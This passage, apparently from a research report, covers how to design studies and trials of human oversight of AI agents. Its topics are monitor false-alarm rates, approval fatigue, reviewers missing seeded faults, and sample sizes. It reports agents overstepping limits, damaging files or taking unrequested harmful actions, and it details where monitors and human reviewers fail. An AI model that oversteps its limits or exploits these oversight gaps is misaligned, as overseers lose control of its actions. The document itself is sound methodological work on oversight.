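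Ancker and colleagues also tested whether alerts lose their effect as they become less new. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But in an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

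The New York study compared clinicians with one another without changing their alerts, so it can't prove that more reminders caused lower acceptance. Repeats are especially hard to interpret because a doctor who considered a reminder and rejected it in March may have good reason to reject it again in June. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

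Asking people how tired they are of alerts is an unreliable alternative. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed badly timed alerts, such as those that appear when a clinician opens a patient's record for another purpose. One participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. A system that staff ignore could therefore score well on a fatigue questionnaire.

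### When it is right to override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of drug-safety alerts. A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are inattentive.

Suppose software gives 1,000 warnings, of which only 100 call for a change of prescription. A perfectly attentive doctor acts on those 100 and overrides the other 900. Another doctor reads none of the warnings and overrides nine in ten at random. Both have an override rate of 90%, so the rate can't be used to distinguish them, even though the second doctor misses about 90 of the 100 warnings that matter.

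Researchers therefore ask pharmacists or doctors to judge whether each override was right. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63% for allergy warnings but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. Clinicians often gave as their reason for an override that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician accepted an interaction warning were 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. At that ratio, if clinicians accepted half of the warnings about drugs new to the patient, they would accept about 3% of the warnings about drugs the patient had already received.

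People who override many alerts can still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode drug interaction warnings most often, and found that 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. A study of AI oversight should likewise count the harmful actions that overseers let through, instead of treating every dismissed alert as a failure.

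### Removing useless alerts

The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts, but the override rate is a poor measure of whether this works. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists paid no more attention to alerts than before. If they accept 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will still accept 7 of the remaining 50, which is an override rate of 86%.

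A Dutch trial measured outcomes closer to patients' safety. Nine intensive-care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, patients received 12–14% fewer of these combinations and spent less time in intensive care. This is good evidence for selective warnings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing alerts, because only five of the units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the trial measured the effect of introducing them.

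### How a good monitor produces mostly false alarms

AI oversight has the same problem in a more extreme form, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so only about 1.8% of its alerts are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

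share of alerts that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is very small, the result depends mostly on *f*. Raising *s* from 90% to 100% would add one correct alert in this example, whereas halving *f* would remove 250 false ones.

If an overseer spends two minutes reading the explanation for each alert, all 509 take about 17 hours. An overseer with one hour has about seven seconds for each. Explanations that can be read in 30 seconds would save almost 13 hours, which could help more than a small improvement in accuracy. Adding 30 seconds per alert would lengthen the review by more than four hours.

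Real monitors can do much better than this hypothetical one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The table applies those rates to the same 10,000 actions.

| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time |
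|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical monitor | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 17 hours |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% | 29 hours |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 1.6 hours |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but loses one harmful action in ten. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents but had only 52 real cases of harmful overeagerness, so the share of harmful actions flagged is much less certain than the false-alarm rate.

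How useful an explanation tool appears will depend heavily on which of these monitors supplies the alerts. Researchers who show overseers a set of alerts in which half are real will not learn whether the tool is useful when 98% are false.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

The largest test of repeated approvals comes from Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that the company's classifier would replace manual approval as the default on most individual and team plans, and reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. As with overrides, that rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. Users do sometimes refuse approval, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

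The company therefore also reported a test of whether people catch dangerous commands. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it.

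Testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue would produce this drop, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who approved everything quickly from the start. Testers also missed about 83% of the commands early in a session, so fatigue over the session can't be the main reason they missed so many.

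Anthropic doesn't say how often testers blocked safe commands, or how often the classifier did so in this test. Someone who blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the results don't show how well either could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Testers may also have been less careful than developers protecting their own code, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated.

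The company had a clear interest in the result because it was justifying a change to its product. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is much too large to be chance, but an independent team should repeat the test with developers working on their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in many ways.

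People also avoid prompts by switching them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

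Users' approvals may not express what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A company that trains a monitor on past approvals could therefore teach it to allow actions that users approved without considering them.

### Fewer prompts, but no better protection

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could replace some permission prompts with rules. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

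People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven unrequested ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved every action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

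Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's experiment can't confirm this, and some participants joined the rules group later without random assignment. The experiment also had too few prompts to test long-term fatigue. Still, it gives reason to doubt that people will use the time saved by fewer prompts to read the remaining ones more carefully.

### Seven months of code review

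Field studies can follow the same people for much longer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

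The reviewers may have become careless, they may have learned which kinds of change they could safely approve, or the agents' code may have improved and needed fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. In their analysis, approval depended on how many reviews a person had done and hardly at all on the date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the code.

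The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as reviewers wrote less. Most of that time was probably waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found no clear decline in how varied, technical or constructive their comments were. An organisation that monitored only the wording of comments would probably not notice that its reviewers were approving more.

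### Confident programmers who missed defects

Overseers can also miss faults when they have only a few cases and plenty of time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave each of 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

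Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed this, but rerunning the supplied example would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant. An explanation could help by suggesting which requirement to test.

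Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking the code. A very short review time is still a useful warning sign, because nobody can check a long program in ten seconds.

A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the finding needs a larger test. If it holds, a company that occasionally plants a fault to keep its overseers alert may lose the benefit after a few correct actions.

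### Designing a study with a realistic workload

Better evidence on the approval screen can help people refuse harmful actions in a short session. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them harmful. People approved 55% of the harmful actions with an ordinary prompt and 24% with a screen that showed the user's original instructions, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action. With the fuller screen, they also approved fewer harmless actions (86% instead of 92%) and took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16.

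At those speeds, 200 decisions would take about 111 minutes with the fuller screen and 54 with the ordinary one. Twelve decisions can't show whether people would keep taking the extra time. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, so many of them would probably start to skim. Hossain and colleagues also recommend varying the proportion of harmful requests.

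A short study can favour a tool that makes developers catch fewer harmful requests over a longer workload. Suppose explanations raise the share of harmful requests that developers catch while reading carefully from 40% to 60%, but tire them so that they read carefully for 20 requests instead of 40. After that, they catch 10% with or without explanations. A study with 20 requests would find a benefit of 20 percentage points. Over 200 requests, with the harmful ones spread evenly, developers would catch 15% with explanations and 16% without.

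To test whether fatigue changes the benefit of explanations, researchers could randomly assign developers to handle 20 or 200 requests and give explanations to a random half of each group. The harmful requests should be few and appear at random positions, so that the same request comes early for some people and late for others. Researchers can then compare the benefit of explanations at the tenth and two-hundredth requests without confusing fatigue with the difficulty of particular cases.

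Studies should vary session length separately from the number of requests, because 200 requests in an hour may affect people differently from 200 in a day. A study of alerts from a monitor should also vary the share of alerts that are false. If performance falls mainly when the pace increases, overload is the likelier cause. If it falls mainly when more alerts are false, people have probably learned to ignore them.

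Researchers should record how long people spend on each request and its explanation, and give both groups the same total time for the whole queue. A tool that improves each decision but doubles the time it takes may leave half the queue unread, and a study that fixed the time for each case would not show this.

Participants should be able to choose "Always Allow" if real users can. Researchers would then count every harmful action this setting lets through as a miss, even though the participant never saw it.

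## Choosing participants and sample size, and moving to a trial in real work

A realistic workload takes hours or weeks of each participant's time, and researchers often save money by recruiting whoever is easiest to find. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed studies of heat maps and found that at least 61.8% recruited members of the public, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 8.8% recruited subject experts. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), many evaluations relied on college students even when the tool was for doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three experts.

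Crowd workers are paid and often want to finish quickly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns that they may therefore use a system less than its intended users would. An explanation that takes a minute to read could fail with crowd workers and still help a professional. But novices may also gain more from a tool because they know less. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts who inspected items for defects overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong predictions with explanations and 65.8% without them. An experienced inspector might have spotted more of those mistakes unaided.

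In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, skill at the task mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects in an agent's code, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, a company that employs experienced engineers should not expect results from students to apply to them.

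Researchers can use laypeople and experts for different purposes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) divided laypeople playing blackjack into eight groups, but divided experts diagnosing skin diseases into only two. A team with ten versions of an explanation could likewise test them all on crowd workers, discard the worst, and test the best on professional reviewers. This works only if the two populations respond to the tool similarly, which the team can check by also testing one of the discarded versions on the reviewers.

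### Several readers and the same cases

Radiologists have a standard design for experiments with few experts, called the multi-reader, multi-case study. Several radiologists, called readers, judge the same set of images with and without a new technique. The FDA requires a study of this kind before it allows some imaging products on the market, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Readers see the images in random order, and often wait at least a month before judging the same image again so that they don't remember it.

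The results have to generalise to new reviewers and new cases. If four people review 500 agent transcripts each, their 2,000 decisions provide a lot of information about those four people but little about the next reviewer the company hires. If 500 people review the same four transcripts, the study provides little information about how people would perform on other transcripts. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% of attempts at another, so using only one of these tasks would have given a very misleading estimate of their ability.

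Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe the usual statistical model:

score of reader *j* with display *i* = μ + τ*ᵢ* + R*ⱼ* + (τR)*ᵢⱼ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

Here μ is the overall average, and τ*ᵢ* is the effect of the display, which the study is meant to measure. R*ⱼ* is the reader's general skill, which cancels out when the same reader uses both displays. (τR)*ᵢⱼ* is the extra amount by which a display helps or hinders that reader. It does not cancel out, and only more readers can reduce the uncertainty it causes. ε*ᵢⱼ* is the remaining error, which depends partly on the cases the researchers happened to choose.

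Their example uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. The researchers calculated how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, the probability that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one.

| Readers | Results apply to | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
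| 3 | Other readers and other patients | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | Other readers and other patients | 213 |
| 8 | Other readers and other patients | 134 |
| 5 | Other readers, but only these patients | 166 |
| 5 | Other patients, but only these readers | 126 |

Even 2,000 patients would not be enough with only three readers, because extra patients can't show how much readers differ. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study whose results are meant to apply to other readers. A study with fewer can still be useful if its report limits the conclusion to those readers.

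Letting every reader use both displays also reduces the number of readers needed. For about the same number of patients, the study would need eight readers if each used both kinds of scan, but 20 if each used only one.

A reviewer may remember a dramatic fault in a transcript for much longer than a month. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing each transcript to each reviewer only once. One reviewer sees the odd-numbered transcripts with an explanation and the even-numbered ones without, and the next reviewer sees the reverse. Every transcript then appears equally often in both conditions.

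### How many people a study needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically clear result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare the average scores of two separate groups, the number of people in each group should be

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

where *d* is the standardised mean difference. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, halving the expected effect quadruples the sample.

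A study needs about 1,936 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.09, Haag's pooled estimate of what explanations add to AI advice. With 25 people per group, it can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8 or more, which is larger than the average benefit of AI advice and explanations together over no help. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 25 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.55 to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is 0.09, every significant positive result will overstate it at least sixfold.

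A paired design, in which each person works both with and without explanations, needs far fewer people. The total is

*n* = 15.68 × (1 − *r*) / *d*²

where *r* is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. If *r* is 0.5, an effect of 0.09 requires 968 people in total instead of 3,872. If *r* is zero, it still requires only half as many, because everyone contributes two scores. Short tests tend to have a low *r*, since a score on ten cases depends heavily on luck. The saving is also worthless if people carry over what they learned from the explanations into the other condition.

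Many oversight studies count decisions instead of averaging scores. To compare a catch rate of *p*₁ with one of *p*₂, each group needs

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

decisions, as long as they are independent of one another.

The study by Hossain and colleagues had promising results but was too small to confirm them. They compared their fuller screen with the ordinary approval prompt and with a log that listed the screen's facts in time order. People approved 24.2% of harmful requests with the fuller screen and 32.5% with the log. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. By the formula, a study needs about 455 harmful requests per group to detect a difference of this size reliably, and this one had 120.

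### When decisions come from the same people

Those 120 decisions came from 20 people who each judged six harmful requests, so they were not independent. A careless person may approve all six. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike one person's decisions are. It is the share of all variation in the decisions that comes from differences between people. If each person makes *m* decisions, the required number of decisions grows by the design effect:

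design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With 20 decisions per person and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so a study needs almost twice as many decisions as the simple formula gives. Asking each person for more decisions soon adds little. At this ICC, 20 decisions from one reviewer are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, 100 are equivalent to about 17, and the equivalent number stays below 20 however many decisions the reviewer makes.

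An ICC of 0.05 is plausible for this kind of work. In the programming experiment, the differences among beginner, intermediate and advanced programmers would by themselves produce an ICC of about 0.06 if the reported rates were exact. Researchers should estimate the ICC from a pilot study, because an ICC of 0.10 instead of 0.05 would raise the design effect from 1.95 to 2.9.

Results also cluster by case, since everyone may miss the same difficult fault. Hossain and colleagues accounted for both kinds of clustering in their analysis by letting approval rates vary between participants and between scenarios. In radiology, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* also treats its readers and cases as samples from larger populations.

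### Behaviour in the laboratory

A large experiment can precisely measure the wrong behaviour. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared radiologists' performance in the laboratory and the clinic. For the laboratory readings, nine experienced radiologists reread breast X-rays that they or their colleagues had already judged in the clinic. They had performed better on average in the clinic, and had differed less from one another. A laboratory study could therefore underestimate how well professional reviewers perform at work and overestimate how many of them a trial needs.

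People may also raise more false alarms in a study. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists who could recall as many women as they wished for further tests recalled between 18.5% and 34.0%, compared with about 10% at a first screening in Australian practice. This may be because no woman would actually have to come back, because the radiologists expected more cancers than usual, or because they lacked the patients' histories and earlier images. A transcript reviewer in an experiment might escalate every doubtful case because no colleague will have to investigate it.

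### From silent running to a full trial

Medical researchers move AI tools into practice in stages. The first is silent running, in which the software processes real cases but nobody sees its output. An AI company could silently run an explanation tool on live transcripts to find out whether it can process very long ones, how often it fails and how much delay it adds. Silent running can't show whether explanations help reviewers, but the company can use the same weeks to measure how many faults they catch without explanations.

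The next step is a small live evaluation, in which a few reviewers use the tool for real decisions while researchers watch for misunderstandings, delays and workarounds. DECIDE-AI is the medical reporting guideline for this stage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its four concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, covers the intended users, how the system will fit into care and its intended effect on patients. A report on an oversight tool could likewise describe the reviewers, their workflow and the harm the tool is meant to prevent.

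The next step is a randomised trial. If reviewers work closely together, those with explanations may pass on what they learn to those without. A cluster trial prevents this by randomising whole teams. In a stepped-wedge trial, all teams start without the tool and switch to it one after another in random order. Dutch intensive-care units used this design to test selective drug warnings. It suits a company that intends to give everyone the tool eventually, but reviewers make more of their decisions with the tool in the later months. If the agent improves during the trial, the change in its faults may look like an effect of the tool on the catch rate, so the analysis has to account for time.

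Two further guidelines apply to full trials, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the final report. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, the report should describe how people interacted with the AI, what skills they needed and what happened when the AI was wrong. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced CONSORT-AI, which added 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials.

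*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials against CONSORT-AI. The typical trial met 90% of the requirements, but many did not state the algorithm's version. This would be a serious omission in a trial of AI oversight, where the agent, the monitor and the explanation tool may each change within weeks. The company should either freeze all three during the trial or record the versions behind every decision.

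### Skills after months of use

A session of an hour or two can't show whether people lose skills by relying on a tool. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors' detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points after the software came into routine use (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed 1,443 examinations without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

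The UCSF CODEX commentary *Editor's Pick* stresses that the best performers declined the most. Chance may partly explain this. Each doctor performed an average of only about 42 examinations in the first period, so luck could easily move an individual's rate by seven points. Doctors who were lucky in the first period would tend to have lower rates in the second even if their skill had not changed.

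*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill.

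The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't contradict the Polish one. The odds ratio for experienced doctors was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, the lower end of which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The researchers planned for 688 examinations per phase in each experience group, which gives 80% power to detect a rise from 30% to 35% if the groups are combined, but only about 50% in each group separately.

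The Polish study also measured doctors' skill while they were still using AI for some of their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of a reviewer whose tool is unavailable for a day, or who has to judge some transcripts without it.

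Longer studies are harder to interpret because people also gain experience. Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". But ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. To separate the two, researchers need a randomised group that works for just as long without the tool.

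### A trial for reviewers of agent transcripts

Suppose a company employs people to review transcripts of its coding agents' work, and wants to know whether explanations help them find serious faults. Reviewers currently catch 14% of the faults that the company seeds among real transcripts, about the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The company decides that the tool would be worth its cost if it raised this rate to 20%.

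The formula for two catch rates gives

7.84 × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.06² ≈ 611

seeded faults per group. If each reviewer sees 20 faults and the ICC is 0.05, the design effect of 1.95 raises this to about 1,192. Each group therefore needs 60 reviewers, and the company should recruit about 66 in case some leave.

The 20% catch rate is a target rather than a forecast. Hillis and Schartz advise planning around the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and earlier experiments suggest that explanations often produce an improvement of less than six points. If the tool only raised the catch rate from 14% to 15%, a trial would need almost 1,900 reviewers per group to detect the change reliably. A company with a normal workforce can't test for an improvement that small, even if it would value one.

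**Comparison.** The company randomly chooses which reviewers see the explanation. Both groups work the same hours and see the same transcripts, monitor alerts and confidence scores. The company should randomise individuals if it can, because randomising teams requires more reviewers. If decisions by different members of the same team have a correlation of just 0.02, the design effect rises to 5.55, and each group needs 17 teams of ten.

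Reviewers should see different sets of 20 faults. If the sets come from a pool of 200, an average of 12 reviewers would see each fault, six with the explanation and six without. The results would then provide some evidence about serious faults in general, and the analysis could show whether the tool helps with only a few of them.

The trial's main endpoint is the share of seeded faults that reviewers escalate for the right reason before they close the transcript. Assessors check the reasons without knowing which group each reviewer is in. Speed and confidence are secondary endpoints. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

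**Duration.** Reviewers first practice for a week, because raters in other experiments improved with experience. The trial then runs for four weeks. Each reviewer handles 50 transcripts a day, or 1,000 in total. The 20 seeded faults appear at random times, averaging one a day. That is probably more often than serious faults occur naturally, but much less often than in most experiments.

**False-alarm limit.** The company also requires that the tool raise the share of harmless transcripts that reviewers escalate by no more than three percentage points, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that limit. If reviewers normally escalate 5% of harmless transcripts and the ICC is again 0.05, the interval will extend about 1.8 points either side of the estimate, so a tool that causes no extra false alarms will very probably pass. Three points is a generous limit, since it would allow about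 29 extra false alarms per reviewer over the four weeks in return for about one extra fault caught. A company that wants a stricter limit needs a more precise comparison, which it can get by adding reviewers or by using a record of each reviewer's false alarms from before the trial.

**Stopping rule.** An independent committee looks at the results once, when reviewers have seen half of the faults. It stops the trial for benefit only if the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, is below 0.005. The final analysis then uses a threshold of 0.048 instead of the usual 0.05. Using 0.05 at both looks would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%. The committee can stop the trial sooner for harm, for example if reviewers with explanations catch clearly fewer faults, or if a real incident suggests that an explanation misled someone.

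**Skills.** For the next six months, the groups keep their assigned displays, but on 20 randomly chosen days nobody has explanations. Each reviewer sees one new seeded fault on each of those days. With 60 reviewers per group, comparing the groups on those days can reliably detect a fall in the unaided catch rate from 14% to about 9%. If the tool has already clearly succeeded, the company may not want to withhold it from the control group for another six months, and will have to weigh that drawback against the value of knowing whether reviewers can still work without it.

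Few companies can spare 120 reviewers. A crossover version would need about 60, provided the tool helps them all about equally. Each person would work for two weeks with explanations and two weeks without, in random order, and see ten faults in each period. But this version can't measure long-term loss of skill, and effects carried over from the first period into the second could distort the comparison.

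### Objections to seeding faults

Reviewers may resent being deceived by their employer and suspect that every odd transcript is a test. The company can reduce the deception by telling them beforehand that some transcripts will contain planted faults, without saying which. It should also promise not to use individual results to decide pay or discipline, since otherwise reviewers will have a reason to escalate everything.

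This warning may make people more careful than usual, so both groups may catch more faults than they would without it. The comparison remains fair because both groups receive the warning. The alternative is to keep the seeding secret, which will work only until someone recognises a planted fault and tells colleagues.

Planted faults can also do real damage if the company handles them badly. The company must make sure that a planted command can never run, and that engineers don't investigate it as a real incident if a reviewer escalates it. Software can intercept the escalation once the reviewer has submitted it. The company also has to keep planted cases out of its incident statistics and the data it uses to train monitors.

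A more fundamental objection is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. If they look artificial, reviewers may learn to recognize signs of planting instead of the faults themselves. The company can build planted faults from past incidents, then ask experienced reviewers outside the trial to tell them from real ones. If these reviewers do much better than chance, the planted faults should be made more realistic. This check covers only the kinds of fault the company already knows about, so the trial should also record real faults that reviewers missed and that were discovered later.

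In a trial, reviewers should be told which planted faults they missed only at the end, though some companies may want to tell them straight away so that they learn from it. Feedback can make people more suspicious as well as more skilful. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a training set with immediate feedback and then a second set. In the second set, they found more of the cancers (sensitivity rose by 11.4%) but correctly cleared a smaller share of the healthy cases (specificity fell by 18.5%). The two sets contained different images, which could account for some of the change.

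Despite these problems, missed faults are hard to measure without planting some, since nobody knows how many real ones reviewers have overlooked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting synthetic failures into the approval stream to test human oversight regularly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers, and reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. A trial that plants faults only in transcripts reviewers already see can't detect failures earlier in that process, so the company should also plant some before the monitor makes its selection, and count separately those that never reach a person.

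## Analysing the results and reading a null finding

The simplest summary of a trial is the share of decisions each group got right, but this can hide a real effect. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right. Explanations raise the share of right answers that people accept from 70% to 80%, but also raise the share of wrong answers they accept from 30% to 40%. People then decide correctly in 70% of cases with or without explanations. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would report no effect, although people with explanations accepted a third more wrong answers.

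### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Discrimination is a person's ability to tell right AI output from wrong output. The acceptance threshold is how convincing an output has to seem before the person accepts it. Researchers calculate both from two rates:

- hit rate *H* = right answers accepted / all right answers
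- false-acceptance rate *F* = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers
- discrimination *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- threshold *c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of 0, and someone who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a *d′* of about 2. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting.

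In the example above, *d′* is 1.05 without explanations and 1.09 with them, while the threshold falls from 0 to −0.29. The explanations made people more willing to accept answers but hardly any better at judging them.

The same calculation changes the picture of the experiment in which Palod and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers to hard exam questions:

| What people saw | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | *d′* | *c* |
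|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
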